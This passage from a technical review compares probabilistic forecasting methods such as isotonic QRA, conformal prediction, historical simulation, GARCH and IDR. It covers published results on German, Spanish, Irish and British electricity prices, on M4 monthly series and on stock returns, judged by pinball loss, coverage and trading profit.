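Lipiecki and Uniejewski tested the methods on German day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024 in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025). They gave every method the same 364-day calibration sample and the same 25 point forecasts, which came from 25 neural networks that differed only in the randomness of their training.

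Isotonic QRA is QRA with one constraint:

q̂(τ) = β₀(τ) + Σ βᵢ(τ)·ŷᵢ, with every βᵢ(τ) ≥ 0

In isotonic QRA, only the constant β₀ may be negative, so no quantile forecast can fall when a point forecast rises. This is reasonable when every input is a forecast of the same price, and it rules out unstable combinations such as 3·A − 2·B. The constraint also sets most weights to exactly zero. On average, 14% were above zero, or between three and four forecasts out of 25. LASSO QRA kept about as many, but the forecaster has to choose its penalty strength by fitting the model repeatedly. Producing one day's forecasts took about 10 minutes with LASSO, 20 seconds with isotonic QRA and a thousandth of a second with conformal prediction or historical simulation.

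Before the regression, Lipiecki and Uniejewski sorted the 25 forecasts for each hour from lowest to highest. Sorting allows the interval to widen whenever the networks disagree. Suppose the estimated quantiles are

5% quantile: −10 + lowest forecast

95% quantile: 12 + highest forecast

If the forecasts range from 78 to 82, the interval runs from 68 to 94 and is 26 wide. If they range from 70 to 90, it runs from 60 to 102 and is 42 wide. Without sorting the forecasts, a linear equation could not respond to disagreement in both directions. In the study, the regressions used the lowest and highest forecasts most often, the lowest more in the lower quantiles and the highest more in the upper ones.

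The table gives the average pinball loss over all 99 percentiles, and at the two bounds of each interval:

| Method | All percentiles | 80% interval | 90% interval | 96% interval | 98% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 6.168 | 4.425 | 2.925 | 1.603 | 1.002 |
| Conformal, constant width | 6.172 | 4.448 | 2.945 | 1.607 | 0.995 |
| QRA | 6.256 | 4.227 | 2.760 | 1.566 | 1.088 |
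| QRM | 5.955 | 4.055 | 2.603 | 1.389 | 0.855 |
| LASSO QRA | 5.868 | 3.853 | 2.416 | 1.266 | 0.788 |
| Isotonic QRA | 5.875 | 3.864 | 2.427 | 1.273 | 0.781 |

Isotonic QRA's advantage over historical simulation grew towards the tails. Its loss was 5% lower over all percentiles, 13% lower for 80% intervals, 17% lower for 90% intervals and 22% lower for 98% intervals. In tests of predictive ability, isotonic QRA was significantly better than every method except LASSO QRA at all four interval levels.

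Plain QRA beat historical simulation for the 80%, 90% and 96% intervals but did worse for the 98% interval and on average over all percentiles. For that average to be worse, it must also have done worse at some percentiles nearer the median. In the far tails, it had very little information for estimating 26 coefficients, since fewer than four of the 364 days should fall below the 1% quantile.

QRM has two coefficients instead of 26. The formula from the previous section predicts that this should lower the loss by 6% over all percentiles, 13% for 90% intervals and 31% for 98% intervals. The actual reductions were 5%, 6% and 21%. As with Uniejewski's results, the formula correctly predicts a larger gain in the tails but overstates it. Part of the reason may be that QRM ignores disagreement between the networks, since isotonic QRA keeps that information and did better.

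The results also varied with volatility. Over all percentiles, isotonic QRA's loss was lower than historical simulation's by 7% in 2021 and 10% in 2023, but by only 1% to 4% in the other years. Volatility rose sharply during 2021 and fell back in 2023, so in both years a 364-day pool contained many errors from before the change.

Conformal prediction and historical simulation had good coverage at 96% and 98%, but their misses fell unevenly between the two tails. Plain QRA's misses were more evenly split but too frequent. Isotonic QRA came closest to combining the right coverage with an even split.

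### Rankings that repeat

Uniejewski's study, described in the section on QRA, also used calibration samples of the same length for all its methods, 182 days. The next table compares its results with those of Lipiecki and Uniejewski. Each figure is the change in pinball loss relative to historical simulation, so a negative number is an improvement. The tail columns cover the ten outer percentiles in Uniejewski and the bounds of the 98% interval in Lipiecki and Uniejewski.

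| Method | Germany 2017–2023, all / tails | Spain 2017–2023, all / tails | Germany 2020–2024, all / tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | +0.3% / −0.8% | +0.2% / −0.8% | +0.1% / −0.7% |
| QRA | +0.2% / +2.8% | +0.3% / +3.1% | +1.4% / +8.6% |
| QRM | −0.9% / −2.8% | −0.4% / −1.0% | −3.5% / −14.7% |

In all three cases, conformal prediction was slightly worse than historical simulation overall and slightly better in the tails. These studies used constant-width conformal intervals, which differ from historical simulation essentially only in being symmetric, and this symmetry changed the loss by less than 1%. Kath and Ziel's earlier percentile results look similar, but their much larger gains in the tails came mainly from normalisation.

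QRM also repeatedly outperforms QRA, with a larger advantage in the tails each time. QRA's coverage also tends to be low. In Uniejewski's study, conformal prediction's 90% intervals covered about 88% of prices in both countries, nearly 4 percentage points more than QRA's. In Kath and Ziel's competition data, however, QRA's coverage of 87.4% was among the highest.

At the 5th and 95th percentiles, plain QRA did better than past errors in some studies and worse in others. It did better on Nord Pool, on the competition data and in the 2020–2024 German study. On German intraday prices, it did worse than past errors from the LASSO or support vector forecast. In Uniejewski's data, it did worse over the ten outer percentiles. The number and quality of QRA's input forecasts differed in each study.

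Conformal prediction again did better on coverage tests in a study by Maciejowska and colleagues, which used 182 days for every method. For 98% intervals on German intraday prices, conformal prediction passed Christoffersen's joint test in 20 of 24 hours, historical simulation in 7 and QRA in none. Conformal prediction may have done better than historical simulation because its intervals are symmetric. With 182 errors, historical simulation has fewer than two beyond each of the 1% and 99% quantiles, while conformal prediction combines the tails and has nearly four. None of the three methods passed for any hour on German day-ahead prices.

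### Rankings by trading profit

A company that trades electricity may care more about profit than about pinball loss. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) examines which statistical measure best identifies profitable forecasts. It uses nine methods, including historical simulation, conformal prediction and several forms of QRA, on German day-ahead prices up to 2023.

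The simulated trader owns a battery and uses the median forecasts to choose the cheapest hour of the next day for buying and the most expensive for selling. The bid to buy equals the upper bound of the prediction interval for the cheap hour, and the offer to sell equals the lower bound for the expensive hour. With a 90% interval, each order should have a 95% chance of being accepted. If the market accepts only one order, the trader has to correct the battery's charge the next day at whatever the price turns out to be.

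Each day, the trader uses the method with the best record over the previous 30 days. Serafin and Uniejewski compared six ways to measure that record:

- average pinball loss over all hours and percentiles
- pinball loss of the two quantiles used for trading
- pinball loss of the buying quantile alone
- pinball loss of the selling quantile alone
- interval coverage over all hours
- coverage in the trading hours, which counts a hit only if the market would have accepted both orders

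Ranking the nine methods by their coverage in the trading hours led to the highest profit per megawatt-hour at almost every interval level. Among the pinball measures, the average over all hours and percentiles did best, even though it includes many quantiles that the trader never uses. One reason may be that 30 days of losses at one or two quantiles are too noisy to rank the methods.

Coverage is not a proper score, because it doesn't account for the width of the interval. But a wide interval costs this trader little, because an accepted order trades at the market price, not the price the trader bid. A generous bid therefore rarely raises the cost, while a rejected bid disrupts the trader's plan. Pinball loss would be a better guide for a buyer who had to hold reserves up to the 95% quantile, because that buyer would pay for any unnecessary width.

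Maciejowska and colleagues simulated a similar battery strategy and found that the most profitable method changed with volatility. Historical simulation did very well in Germany from 2017 to 2020 and in the turbulent years 2021 and 2022. In 2023, when prices were settling down, the other methods consistently beat it. It was also furthest behind isotonic QRA on pinball loss that year.

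## Comparisons on monthly series and financial returns

Forecasters of hourly electricity prices have plenty of data, several competing point forecasts and some advance warning of volatile days. Monthly economic series are much shorter. Daily returns have strongly clustered volatility, but point forecasts of them are almost useless. Tests on monthly series and daily returns help separate general results from those that depend on electricity markets.

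### Monthly series

Zaborowski and colleagues used 14,407 series from the M4 forecasting competition, each 324 months long, covering economic, business, demographic and financial data. The point forecasts came from ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, which combines exponential smoothing with half the slope of a fitted trend. They tested on the last 12 months of each series, forecasting each month from 1 to 12 months ahead.

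The benchmark was the normal distribution given by each model's own formulas. Zaborowski and colleagues compared it with historical simulation, constant-width conformal prediction, quantile regression on the point forecast, and a GARCH model of the errors with normal quantiles. These methods learned from one-month-ahead errors, so the distributions had to be widened for longer horizons. With in-sample errors, the adjustment was

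q̃(τ) = q̂(0.5) + [q̂(τ) − q̂(0.5)]·s(h)/s

where s(h) is the model's own standard deviation for errors h months ahead and s is the standard deviation of its residuals. With out-of-sample errors, s(1) replaced s. The error distribution's shape therefore came from past errors, while its growth with the horizon came from the forecasting model.

The table shows how much each method reduced the CRPS relative to the benchmark, averaged over all horizons. The first figure is for in-sample errors and the second for out-of-sample errors.

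| Method | Theta | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.10% / 2.58% | 3.25% / 1.76% | 3.52% / 3.15% |
| Conformal prediction | 2.56% / 2.33% | 3.14% / 1.79% | 3.67% / 3.37% |
| Quantile regression | 4.59% / 3.48% | 0.52% / 2.30% | 4.53% / 3.91% |
| GARCH | 2.08% / 1.15% | 0.21% / 0.02% | 2.67% / 1.78% |

Quantile regression helped most with Theta and ARIMA forecasts, probably because its intervals can widen as the forecast rises. Many economic series grow over time, and forecast errors tend to grow with them. QRA received only a single point forecast as input, which makes it ordinary quantile regression, so the study did not test whether averaging several forecasts helps.

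### Why in-sample errors usually won

In-sample errors gave the better score in 11 of the 12 combinations. These errors are usually too small, but the adjustment above largely corrects this because s(h) accounts for the number of fitted parameters.

In-sample calibration also had more data, with 312 pairs of forecasts and outcomes at the start of the test period, compared with 240 for out-of-sample calibration. Zaborowski and colleagues note that this may have affected the results, but the effect was probably small. By the earlier formula, in which estimation error raises the CRPS by p/n, the extra 72 pairs should improve historical simulation by only about 0.1 percentage points and quantile regression by about 0.2.

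The age of the errors may matter more. Some of the out-of-sample errors came from models fitted to as few as 72 months of data, while the residuals all came from the latest model. Lee and Scholtes had warned that early errors from a growing window overstate the size of later ones.

The exponential smoothing results may have another explanation. In some of these models, errors grow with the level of the series, so s(h) reflects the current level while s is an average over the whole history. If a series has reached twice its average level, the ratio s(h)/s roughly doubles the interval width. Historical simulation and conformal prediction need this adjustment because they pool errors from all levels. The out-of-sample version doesn't make it, because it divides by s(1), which also reflects the current level.

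Quantile regression has already widened its interval in line with the forecast, so the in-sample ratio widens it a second time. This would explain why quantile regression with exponential smoothing was the only case where out-of-sample errors gave better results. Zaborowski and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for GARCH's poor results with out-of-sample errors.

### The effect of the forecast horizon

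GARCH did best at short horizons, and some versions fell behind the benchmark at longer ones. This fits the way its variance forecasts return to the long-run average. If the weights on the previous squared error and variance add up to 0.8, the gap between the forecast and that average in the twelfth month is only 9% of the gap in the first. After that, GARCH gives a normal distribution much like the benchmark's, with added error from estimating its coefficients.

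For exponential smoothing, the method with the best average rank across series changed with the horizon:

| Months ahead | Best-ranked method | Errors used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GARCH | Out-of-sample |
| 3 | Quantile regression | Out-of-sample |
| 6 | Conformal prediction | In-sample |
| 9 and 12 | Historical simulation | In-sample |

For ARIMA, in-sample GARCH was strong at short horizons and quantile regression led at longer ones. Quantile regression ranked first for Theta at every horizon.

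A method with a smaller average gain did not always have a worse average rank. For ARIMA, in-sample GARCH had a smaller average gain than the other in-sample methods, but its average rank over all horizons was statistically indistinguishable from the best. GARCH probably helped slightly on many series and did badly on a few.

Differences between quantiles can also be hard to see in the CRPS. In the two-regime example, ignoring volatility raised the CRPS by only 5.4% but the loss at the 95% quantile by 35%. A CRPS improvement of 3% or 4% could therefore come with a much larger change in the tails, for better or worse. A company that sets its stock levels at the 95% quantile can't tell from these results which method to use.

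### CAViaR and quantile models for returns

QRA has little to work with on daily returns, because point forecasts barely change from one day to the next. A quantile regression for returns therefore needs other inputs, usually past returns. CAViaR, short for conditional autoregressive value at risk, goes further and also uses its own previous quantile forecast. Engle and Manganelli published the method in 2004. One version resembles GARCH:

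VaR(t)² = b₀ + b₁·VaR(t−1)² + b₂·y(t−1)²

where y is the return. The forecaster chooses the three coefficients separately for each quantile by minimising pinball loss. In filtered historical simulation, one volatility estimate drives every quantile. CAViaR instead lets the 1% quantile react more strongly to a shock than the 5% quantile, or return to normal faster. The drawback is that it must estimate these reactions from very few tail observations.

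Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Quantile autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity*, proposed a related model called quantile GARCH. For the S&P 500 stock index, their fitted equation for the 5% quantile, in percent, was

q(t) = −0.380 − 0.341·( |y(t−1)| + 0.79·|y(t−2)| + 0.79²·|y(t−3)| + … )

A 5% move in either direction lowers the next day's quantile by 1.7 percentage points, and the effect halves about every three days. These numbers can differ at other quantiles.

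### Value-at-Risk by quantile level

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on S&P 500 returns, refitting them every day on the previous 1,000 days. They tested the 5%, 2.5% and 1% tails on 637 days from June 2019 to December 2021, and the more extreme tails on 4,000 days ending on the same date. The following table shows their miss rates converted to counts, with misses below the lower quantile first and misses above the upper quantile second.

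| Probability in each tail | Expected misses per tail | Filtered historical simulation | Quantile GARCH | CAViaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 39 / 26 | 39 / 35 | 38 / 29 |
| 2.5% | 16 | 21 / 13 | 19 / 15 | 22 / 15 |
| 1% | 6 | 7 / 7 | 8 / 6 | 8 / 8 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 31 / 24 | 36 / 23 | 35 / 26 |
| 0.25% | 10 | 21 / 12 | 22 / 16 | 25 / 15 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 13 / 7 | 11 / 9 | 18 / 11 |

In the first three rows, the methods differ by at most three misses in the lower tail, which is too small a difference to rank them. They differ more on Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test, which checks whether recent misses help predict the next one. For the lower 5% quantile, the test rejected quantile GARCH, with a p-value of 0.01, but not CAViaR, with a p-value of 0.58. Filtered historical simulation was borderline, with a p-value of 0.05.

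Further into the lower tail, all three methods missed too often. At the 0.1% level, the quantile from filtered historical simulation depends on only the lowest one or two of about 1,000 standardised errors. Even under ideal conditions, returns would fall below a quantile based on the second-lowest error about 8 times in 4,000 days, rather than the 4 that the 0.1% level implies.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by fitting several less extreme quantiles together and extrapolating from them with an assumed tail shape. This version had 30, 14 and 6 lower-tail misses at the last three levels, closer to the target than any method in the table. The comparison used miss rates and tests but not pinball loss, so it does not show which method's quantiles were most accurate from day to day.

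In studies that do use pinball loss, rankings vary by market. *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns for Value-at-Risk* (2026) ranks 28 models on eight stock indices. At the 2.5% level, GARCH with Student-t errors (GARCH-t) ranked from 10th to 26th, depending on the index.

*Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) tests value-at-risk forecasts for 92 individual stocks from 2015 to 2023. At the 5% and 10% levels, historical simulation performed about as well as a fine-tuned version of TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model. GARCH models had less stable losses and higher maximum losses. A single piece of news can make a company's shares jump, which may distort volatility estimates in the same way as a one-day spike in electricity prices.

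### Tests with conformal prediction

In *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, Aich, Aich and Jain (2025) compared conformal and volatility-based methods on 13 series of stock indices, cryptocurrencies, commodities and exchange rates. The test covered 1,448 dates from January 2019 to May 2025. For quantile regression, they used boosted decision trees with recent returns and volatility as inputs, then corrected the quantiles with CQR. The table gives results for 95% intervals. The last column is each method's average rank by Winkler score among the 12 methods tested.

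| Method | S&P 500 coverage | Winkler score: S&P 500 | Bitcoin | Gold | Average rank, 13 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 93.2% | 8.67 | 26.53 | 6.10 | 7.7 |
| Filtered historical simulation | 94.7% | 5.99 | 26.35 | 6.01 | 3.1 |
| GARCH-t | 95.0% | 6.14 | 26.20 | 6.04 | 2.2 |
| Quantile regression | 83.8% | 9.72 | 31.91 | 8.23 | 11.8 |
| CQR | 95.1% | 7.11 | 28.01 | 6.33 | 7.2 |
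| ACI | 94.4% | 6.94 | 28.78 | 6.38 | 7.0 |

CQR's coverage was closest to 95% on average across the series, but its Winkler scores were mediocre. Aich and colleagues also tested a version of CQR that can widen intervals but never narrow them, which gave the same forecast as CQR more than 96% of the time. They compared this version's Winkler score with those of four volatility-based methods on each series. The volatility-based method was significantly better in 42 of the 52 comparisons, and the other ten showed no significant difference.

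CQR also had less data to learn from. Its quantile models used 192 days, with only about five outcomes expected beyond each bound, and its correction used another 60. GARCH-t used up to 750 days and filtered historical simulation up to 500 standardised errors. Some of the difference in scores may therefore be due to sample size rather than conformal prediction.

Plain historical simulation scored 45% worse than the filtered version on the S&P 500, but the two differed by less than 2% on Bitcoin and gold. The S&P 500 difference is close to that in the two-regime example, where the 95% interval from pooled quantiles scores 51% worse than the one from the correct quantiles. Part of Bitcoin's changing volatility came from gaps between the recorded dates. Its variance was four times as high after a five-day gap as after a one-day gap, and none of the methods used the length of the gap as an input.

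During the Covid crash, from February to April 2020, filtered historical simulation covered 95% of S&P 500 returns, compared with 80% for CQR and 65% for plain historical simulation. The order changed for gold, where CQR covered 87%, filtered historical simulation 80% and GARCH-t 71%. Each figure comes from only 55 returns.

Aich and colleagues then tested the lower bounds as 2.5% quantile forecasts. Filtered historical simulation passed the coverage, conditional coverage and dynamic quantile tests on 12 of the 13 series, while CQR passed all three on only one. A one-sided version of CQR did better on coverage. With 60 calibration scores, its guarantee limits the miss rate to 1/61 (1.6%), and its miss rate was consistent with that level on all 13 series. But it passed the dynamic quantile test on only two series, so its misses remained partly predictable.

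Cuonzo and Deliu found a similar problem with two-sided intervals on three US exchange-traded funds. Returns fell below the lower bounds of standard conformal and GARCH-t intervals too often, and exceeded the upper bounds too rarely. Calibrating the two tails separately brought lower-tail coverage closest to the target.

### Conformal corrections on calm and volatile days

Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, applied conformal corrections to three kinds of VaR forecast on 16 portfolios of US shares from 2018 to 2024. One correction was ACI, another gave more weight to recent errors, and a third also gave more weight to errors from days with similar volatility. The table shows how often losses exceeded the 99% VaR on the most volatile fifth of days, where the target is 1%, followed by the average VaR over all days as a percentage of portfolio value.

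| Correction | Historical simulation | GARCH-t | Boosted quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55% / 3.89% | 0.89% / 3.23% | 4.93% / 2.44% |
| ACI | 1.64% / 5.21% | 0.54% / 3.99% | 1.12% / 4.50% |
| Recent errors weighted more | 1.21% / 5.54% | 0.59% / 3.88% | 1.04% / 4.47% |
| Recent and similar days weighted more | 0.82% / 6.27% | 0.45% / 4.63% | 1.30% / 3.92% |

Schmitt sorted days by volatility measured beforehand, which makes the results a direct check of conditional coverage. On volatile days, historical simulation reached a miss rate near 1% only with a much higher VaR, which would require a bank to hold more capital. Corrected GARCH-t had fewer misses on those days with a lower VaR.

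Misses were also still predictable after correction when the original forecast adapted slowly. With historical simulation, no correction passed the dynamic quantile test on more than one of the 16 portfolios. With GARCH-t, each of the three corrections in the table passed on 13 portfolios, while the uncorrected forecast passed on four. Schmitt concludes that a conformal correction can complement a volatility model but not replace it.

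GARCH-t's weakness was instead on calm days. On the broad market index, losses exceeded its VaR on 2.3% of the calmest fifth of days, even after the correction that favours recent errors. Low recent volatility seems to have made the forecasts understate the risk of sudden losses.

### How far the electricity results carry over

Ignoring volatility was more harmful further into the tails, as it was in electricity markets. On the most volatile fifth of days in Schmitt's portfolios, uncorrected historical simulation missed 2.7 times as often as it should at the 97.5% level and 3.6 times as often at the 99% level. Constant-width conformal prediction and historical simulation also performed similarly on monthly data, where their CRPS gains differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

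QRA's results are harder to transfer to monthly series and financial returns. Its advantage in electricity forecasting comes partly from combining point forecasts that contain different information or indicate when errors are likely to be large. Neither the monthly nor the financial studies tested it with several forecasts. A forecaster with several good sales models might see similar gains, but a forecaster of daily returns would usually have to add volatility information separately.

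GARCH's success on stock indices is also weak evidence for using it alone on electricity prices, because forecasts of demand, wind and solar output can indicate a tight electricity market before any large error occurs.

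## Recalibrating one forecast or combining several

A forecaster can also use these methods together instead of choosing one. Recalibration adjusts a single model's intervals to correct for its past misses, while combination merges the forecasts of several models or methods.

In a controlled test of combining methods, every method uses the same point forecasts, so a better score can't come from extra information about prices. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron ran such a test in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, combining quantile regression, conformal prediction and isotonic distributional regression (IDR).

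### Isotonic distributional regression

Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, built the method on one assumption: when the point forecast rises, no quantile of the outcome should fall. With a single point forecast as input, it works as follows:

1. Sort the past days by their point forecasts, from lowest to highest.
2. Pick a price level and mark each day 1 if the price was at or below that level, and 0 if it was above.
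3. The marks should never rise along the list. Wherever they do, replace the neighbouring marks with their average until the sequence no longer rises. The results are the estimated probabilities that the price is at or below the chosen level.
4. Repeat for every price in the sample, and interpolate for a new forecast that lies between two old ones.

Suppose the sample has four days, with forecasts of 60, 70, 80 and 90 and prices of 55, 85, 75 and 100. At a price level of 80, the marks are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The second and third are in the wrong order, so both are replaced by their average, one half. A new forecast of 85 lies midway between 80 and 90, whose marks are now one half and 0, so the chance of a price at or below 80 is 25%. Repeating this at the other levels gives a 25% chance of a price of 75, a 25% chance of 85 and a 50% chance of 100.

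IDR has no settings to tune. Henzi and colleagues proved that, among all distributions that respect the ordering, it has the lowest CRPS and the lowest pinball loss at every quantile on the calibration sample. This does not guarantee coverage of new outcomes. IDR can't forecast a price above the highest one in its sample. In the example, it assigns a 100% chance to a price of 100 whenever the forecast is above 90.

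The method can capture changes in spread that follow the point forecast, even when the relationship isn't linear. Its intervals can therefore widen at both very low and very high prices, which ordinary QRA can't do with a single forecast. But Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022), in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, point out that changes in spread can also violate the ordering assumption. Suppose errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on a calm day and 3 on a volatile one. If the forecasts are 50 for the calm day and 100 for the volatile day, the violation is too far out in the tail to matter. If they are 50 and 51, every correct quantile below about the 31st percentile is lower on the volatile day, despite its higher forecast, and IDR can't produce that pattern. Walz and colleagues expect violations to be minor in most applications, because spread usually varies only mildly.

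### Three methods with the same point forecasts

Lipiecki and colleagues forecast German and Spanish day-ahead prices from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2023. They fitted an autoregressive model with LASSO to training windows of four lengths, which gave four point forecasts for each hour. They applied QRM and constant-width conformal prediction to the average of the four forecasts, but applied IDR to each forecast separately and averaged the resulting distributions. For all three methods, they also averaged over calibration samples of 28, 56, 91 and 182 days.

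The combination is the plain average of the three methods' cumulative probabilities at each price. The table gives the pinball loss over the whole test period, calculated from the results for each year. The CRPS is twice the loss over all percentiles. The outer percentiles are 1 to 10 and 90 to 99.

| Method | Germany, all / outer percentiles | Spain, all / outer percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| QRM | 4.72 / 2.05 | 3.85 / 1.70 |
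| Conformal prediction | 4.85 / 2.16 | 3.94 / 1.77 |
| IDR | 4.83 / 2.23 | 3.83 / 1.76 |
| Average of the three | 4.51 / 1.92 | 3.68 / 1.58 |
| Neural network that predicts a distribution | 5.77 / 2.74 | 4.16 / 1.88 |

The average beat the best single method by about 4% over all percentiles and by 6% to 7% in the outer ones. In tests of predictive ability over the full period, it was significantly better than every other method in both markets. Averages of two methods did worse than the average of all three.

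The neural network is a weaker benchmark than it appears because its settings came from German data for 2015 to 2018, and Lipiecki and colleagues did not retune them for the energy crisis. It scored best on the German data in the outer percentiles during the first 18 months of the test.

Part of the combination's success is a mathematical certainty. If F̄ is the average of several distributions Fᵢ, then

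CRPS(F̄) = average of CRPS(Fᵢ) − average of ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x))² dx

The last term measures how much the distributions differ. It can't be negative, so the combination always scores at least as well as its members do on average. The combination beats the best member only if this term is larger than that member's lead over the average. Here the combination improved on the members' average score by 6% in Germany and 5% in Spain, so the three methods must have turned the same forecasts into quite different distributions.

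Lipiecki and colleagues measured each method's contribution with Shapley values, which average the improvement a method brings when it is added to the combination, over every possible order of adding the methods. IDR contributed the most in both markets and conformal prediction the least. In 2023, IDR's share exceeded 75% in both markets. IDR was not the best single method in Germany, so its large contribution there probably reflects how much it differed from the other two.

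IDR did best in 2023, when prices returned to normal after a volatile period. It had the lowest loss of the three methods in both markets and narrowly beat the combination in Spain. This may be because IDR estimates each distribution from days with similar forecasts, so errors from days with very high prices have less influence once prices fall. Constant-width conformal prediction gives those errors the same weight at every price level.

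IDR was weaker in the tails, where QRM beat it in both markets. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* used different point forecasts. IDR again had the best score of all methods there in 2023, but it had the worst score for 98% intervals over the five years. IDR has little data for extreme quantiles because it bases each distribution mainly on a limited group of similar days.

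### Averaging probabilities or averaging bounds

A forecaster can also average the quantiles instead of the probabilities, which gives narrower intervals when the forecasts disagree. Suppose two methods forecast normal distributions with means of 75 and 85, each with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their quantiles gives a 90% interval from 71.8 to 88.2. Averaging their probabilities gives one from 68.6 to 91.4, which is 39% wider because it includes the disagreement about the mean. The wider interval helps if the individual forecasts are overconfident and hurts if they are already wide enough.

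O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting*, took the mean of the lower bounds from quantile regression and from EnbPI and SPCI, the two conformal methods for time series described earlier, and did the same for the upper bounds. They tested this combination on Irish price data from 2019 to 2022, using four forecasting models. The table gives Winkler scores. In the balancing market, the grid operator matches supply and demand close to delivery.

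| Market and forecasting model | Quantile regression | EnbPI | SPCI | Average of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead, nearest neighbour | 57.02 | 51.47 | 56.16 | 54.33 |
| Day-ahead, LASSO autoregression | 61.97 | 37.37 | 35.06 | 39.37 |
| Day-ahead, boosted trees | 29.87 | 32.76 | 31.31 | 29.79 |
| Day-ahead, random forest | 33.70 | 32.14 | 31.65 | 29.99 |
| Day-ahead, mean of four models | 45.64 | 38.43 | 38.55 | 38.37 |
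| Balancing, mean of four models | 118.42 | 119.25 | 123.77 | 118.25 |

O'Connor and colleagues print a day-ahead mean of 42.94 for quantile regression, but their four scores average 45.64.

The combination had the best day-ahead mean, but its lead over EnbPI was only 0.2%. In the balancing market, it came second to a version of QRA that used the conformal methods' forecasts as inputs and scored 118.01. O'Connor and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

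The means also include two models that a forecaster would probably reject. With boosted trees, the best day-ahead model, the combination beat quantile regression by 0.3%. With the same model in the balancing market, quantile regression scored 107.34 and the combination 111.18. The combination's clearest gain was with the day-ahead random forest, where it scored 2.7% better than split conformal prediction, the next best method.

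Averaged bounds, like averaged probabilities, can't score worse than their members' average score. This helps when a forecaster doesn't know which method will fail. Quantile regression failed badly with the LASSO autoregression, and averaging limited the damage, although either conformal method alone would have done better.

In simulated battery trading with the two tree-based models, the combination earned an average of 19,430 euros in the day-ahead market, compared with 19,131 for quantile regression. In the balancing market it earned 10,574, compared with 10,044 for SPCI. These differences are also small, and the simulation left out transaction costs.

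### A corrected network against a combination

Agrawal and O'Sullivan compared recalibrating one forecast with combining several on British day-ahead prices for all 8,759 hours of 2025. They used only information available at 9:20 a.m. on the day before delivery, when the auction closes.

They recalibrated a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours of the day in sequence. Its inputs were the previous day's prices, then forecasts of demand, wind and solar output for the day ahead, along with gas and carbon prices. They trained a separate network for each of 11 quantiles on 728 days of data. They then applied a conformal correction that moves each bound by a quantile of its past misses. A fixed version used the second half of 2024, while a rolling version used the latest 60 days.

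They combined the forecasts using QRA, with quantile forecasts as inputs instead of point forecasts. The regression for the 95% quantile, for example, takes each model's 95% quantile forecast as an input. One version combined the network with a quantile regression forest, and another added the autoregressive benchmark, which is itself a QRA forecast.

| Forecast | CRPS | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width, pounds | Winkler score | Coverage above 200 pounds |
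|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 12% |
| Network, fixed correction | – | 91.2% | 34.3 | 51.3 | 12% |
| Network, rolling correction | – | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 19% |
| Forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 71% |
| Autoregressive benchmark | 6.52 | 89.3% | 37.4 | 71.2 | 6% |
| QRA, two models | 5.23 | 89.3% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |
| QRA, three models | 5.14 | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |

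The rolling correction brought coverage to the target and balanced the misses between the two tails, but the Winkler score got slightly worse. Three-model QRA had the same coverage with narrower intervals and a much better Winkler score. Its CRPS was also significantly lower than the network's (p = 0.01).

In Agrawal and O'Sullivan's results, three-model QRA had the coverage closest to 90%, followed by the network, although they write that the autoregressive benchmark was closest.

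The pinball losses show where each model was strong:

| Forecast | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1.17 | 2.88 | 3.94 | 2.91 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Forest | 1.17 | 3.02 | 4.19 | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.22 |
| Autoregressive benchmark | 1.86 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 3.25 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| QRA, two models | 1.06 | 2.70 | 3.73 | 2.71 | 1.81 | 1.15 |
| QRA, three models | 1.06 | 2.67 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 1.80 | 1.15 |

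The network was better than the forest in the middle of the distribution and worse in the upper tail, and QRA's weights followed this pattern. In the two-model version, the forest usually had the larger weight from the 5% to the 20% quantile and at 90% and 95%, and the network from 30% to 80%. Across all quantiles and weeks, the network's weight ranged from 0.33 to 0.76 and the forest's from 0.37 to 0.73. In the three-model version, the benchmark's typical weight was about 0.10 at the 5%, 90% and 95% quantiles and 0.24 from the median to the 70% quantile. In line with these weights, adding the benchmark improved the centre of the distribution and barely changed the tails.

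About two-thirds of QRA's gain over the network in Winkler score came from the upper bound.

QRA's coverage was better here than in most of the studies described earlier. One likely reason is that Agrawal and O'Sullivan pooled all hours of the day when they estimated the weights, so even the first regression had about 4,400 observations for four coefficients. Hours on the same day are not independent, but overfitting should still be much weaker than with 56 or 182 observations. A LASSO penalty made almost no difference.

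### What the combination had that the correction lacked

Agrawal and O'Sullivan conclude that recalibration and combination "address different failures and are not substitutes". Their results support this for the conformal correction they used, but QRA had an advantage in the comparison because it received the forest's forecasts, while the correction had only the network's.

The forest builds its quantiles from past prices in similar conditions, so earlier spikes remain in its forecasts. It also had inputs that the network lacked, including outage news, interconnector flows and older prices. When Agrawal and O'Sullivan removed the wind forecasts and refitted the models, pinball loss rose by 38% for the forest and 19% for the network. Removing gas prices raised it by 2% for the forest and 20% for the network.

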